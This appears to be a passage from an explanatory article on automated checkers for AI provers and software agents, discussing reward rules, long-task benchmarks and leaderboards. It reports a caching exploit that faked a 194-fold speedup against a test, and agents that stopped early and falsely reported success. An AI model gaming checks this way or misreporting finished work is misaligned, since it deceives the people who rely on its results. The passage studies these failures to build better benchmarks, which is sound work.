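Developers sometimes deliberately introduce false negatives into the checker to save time. Bailey and colleagues gave no reward to any proof containing the Lean command `try`, even a valid one, because their prover often got caught in infinite loops when it used the command. They also penalised attempts that used more than 80% of the permitted length. A model can learn to avoid one command with little loss, but a length penalty could discourage the long proofs that harder theorems need.

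Short delays seem to matter less. Khatri and colleagues let the model keep writing attempts while other chips updated it, so some attempts came from a version several updates old. This made training much more efficient and left the performance ceiling about the same.

Long software tasks take much longer to check. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) presents 69 tasks, each a chain of 5 to 15 engineering requests on one codebase, with two to four hours for each request. An agent that spent three hours on each of ten requests would work for 30 hours before the whole task could be scored. R1-Zero's training took 10,400 updates, which at 30 hours each would take more than 35 years, even if every attempt in a batch ran in parallel. Developers can avoid most of this delay by scoring each request separately, but a score for the third request won't show that its design will cause problems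 in the ninth.

Such checkers also take a lot of work to build. Zeng and colleagues had expert engineers review every task twice, and tried to cheat their own tests. In a task about speeding up encryption code, one attack stored earlier outputs and returned them when the same inputs came back. This appeared to make a function 194 times faster, compared with 38 times for the reference solution, until the researchers changed the inputs on every timed run. The checker can therefore be the bottleneck for long software tasks even when its results are correct.

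### What still fails

Claims about what AI provers can't do quickly become outdated. When Lean's developers opened their leaderboard, lean-eval, they hoped that most of its problems would be too hard for the models then publicly available. ByteDance's Seed Prover led an early version of the leaderboard with 45 solved problems, and Axiom Prover leads a later version with 264. Axiom Prover's solutions include the three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture, Mostow's rigidity theorem and the Hopf problem, which is to find complex coordinates on the six-dimensional sphere.

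The board lists what each system has solved, so it is a poor guide to what remains difficult. It also doesn't measure whether a proof is readable or reusable, because a proof only has to be correct and pass the automatic check.

ProofBench shows more clearly how general-purpose models fail when their turns are limited. Vals AI's *proof bench* reports that models often get stuck searching for a theorem that doesn't exist, trying one variation after another instead of changing their approach. DeepSeek V4 proves nearly everything it submits but scores near the bottom because it hardly ever submits anything. Vals AI describes such models as unable to stop working rather than unable to do mathematics. The problem here lies in the learner, and the remedy may be fairly simple, such as training under the same limit on turns.

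In verified software, agents still struggle to finish whole projects. Lean would have accepted the proofs that the best agent in the Vero study failed to find, so the learner is the cause of this stall too. Specifications still lack a reliable checker.

The November 2026 results from Multi-step SWE show similar trouble with ordinary software, which the benchmark checks with tests rather than proofs. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of nine models, completed every request in 18.5% of its attempts, and 38 of the 69 tasks went unsolved by all nine. The completion rate is low partly because the tasks average 8.3 requests. An agent that succeeded at each request 82% of the time, independently of the others, would complete about 19% of the tasks. But if the failures were spread evenly over the tasks, Opus would have solved about 56% of them at least once in four attempts, and it solved only 31.9%. It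 therefore fails some tasks nearly every time, and more attempts would help much less than the average suggests.

Zeng and colleagues found that failing agents often stopped early and reported success after checking their work only against their own expectations. Many tasks came with public checks the agents could have run, and the instructions gave or cited the material that defined correct behaviour. These agents had stopped looking for their own mistakes, so a better hidden test would not have helped them.
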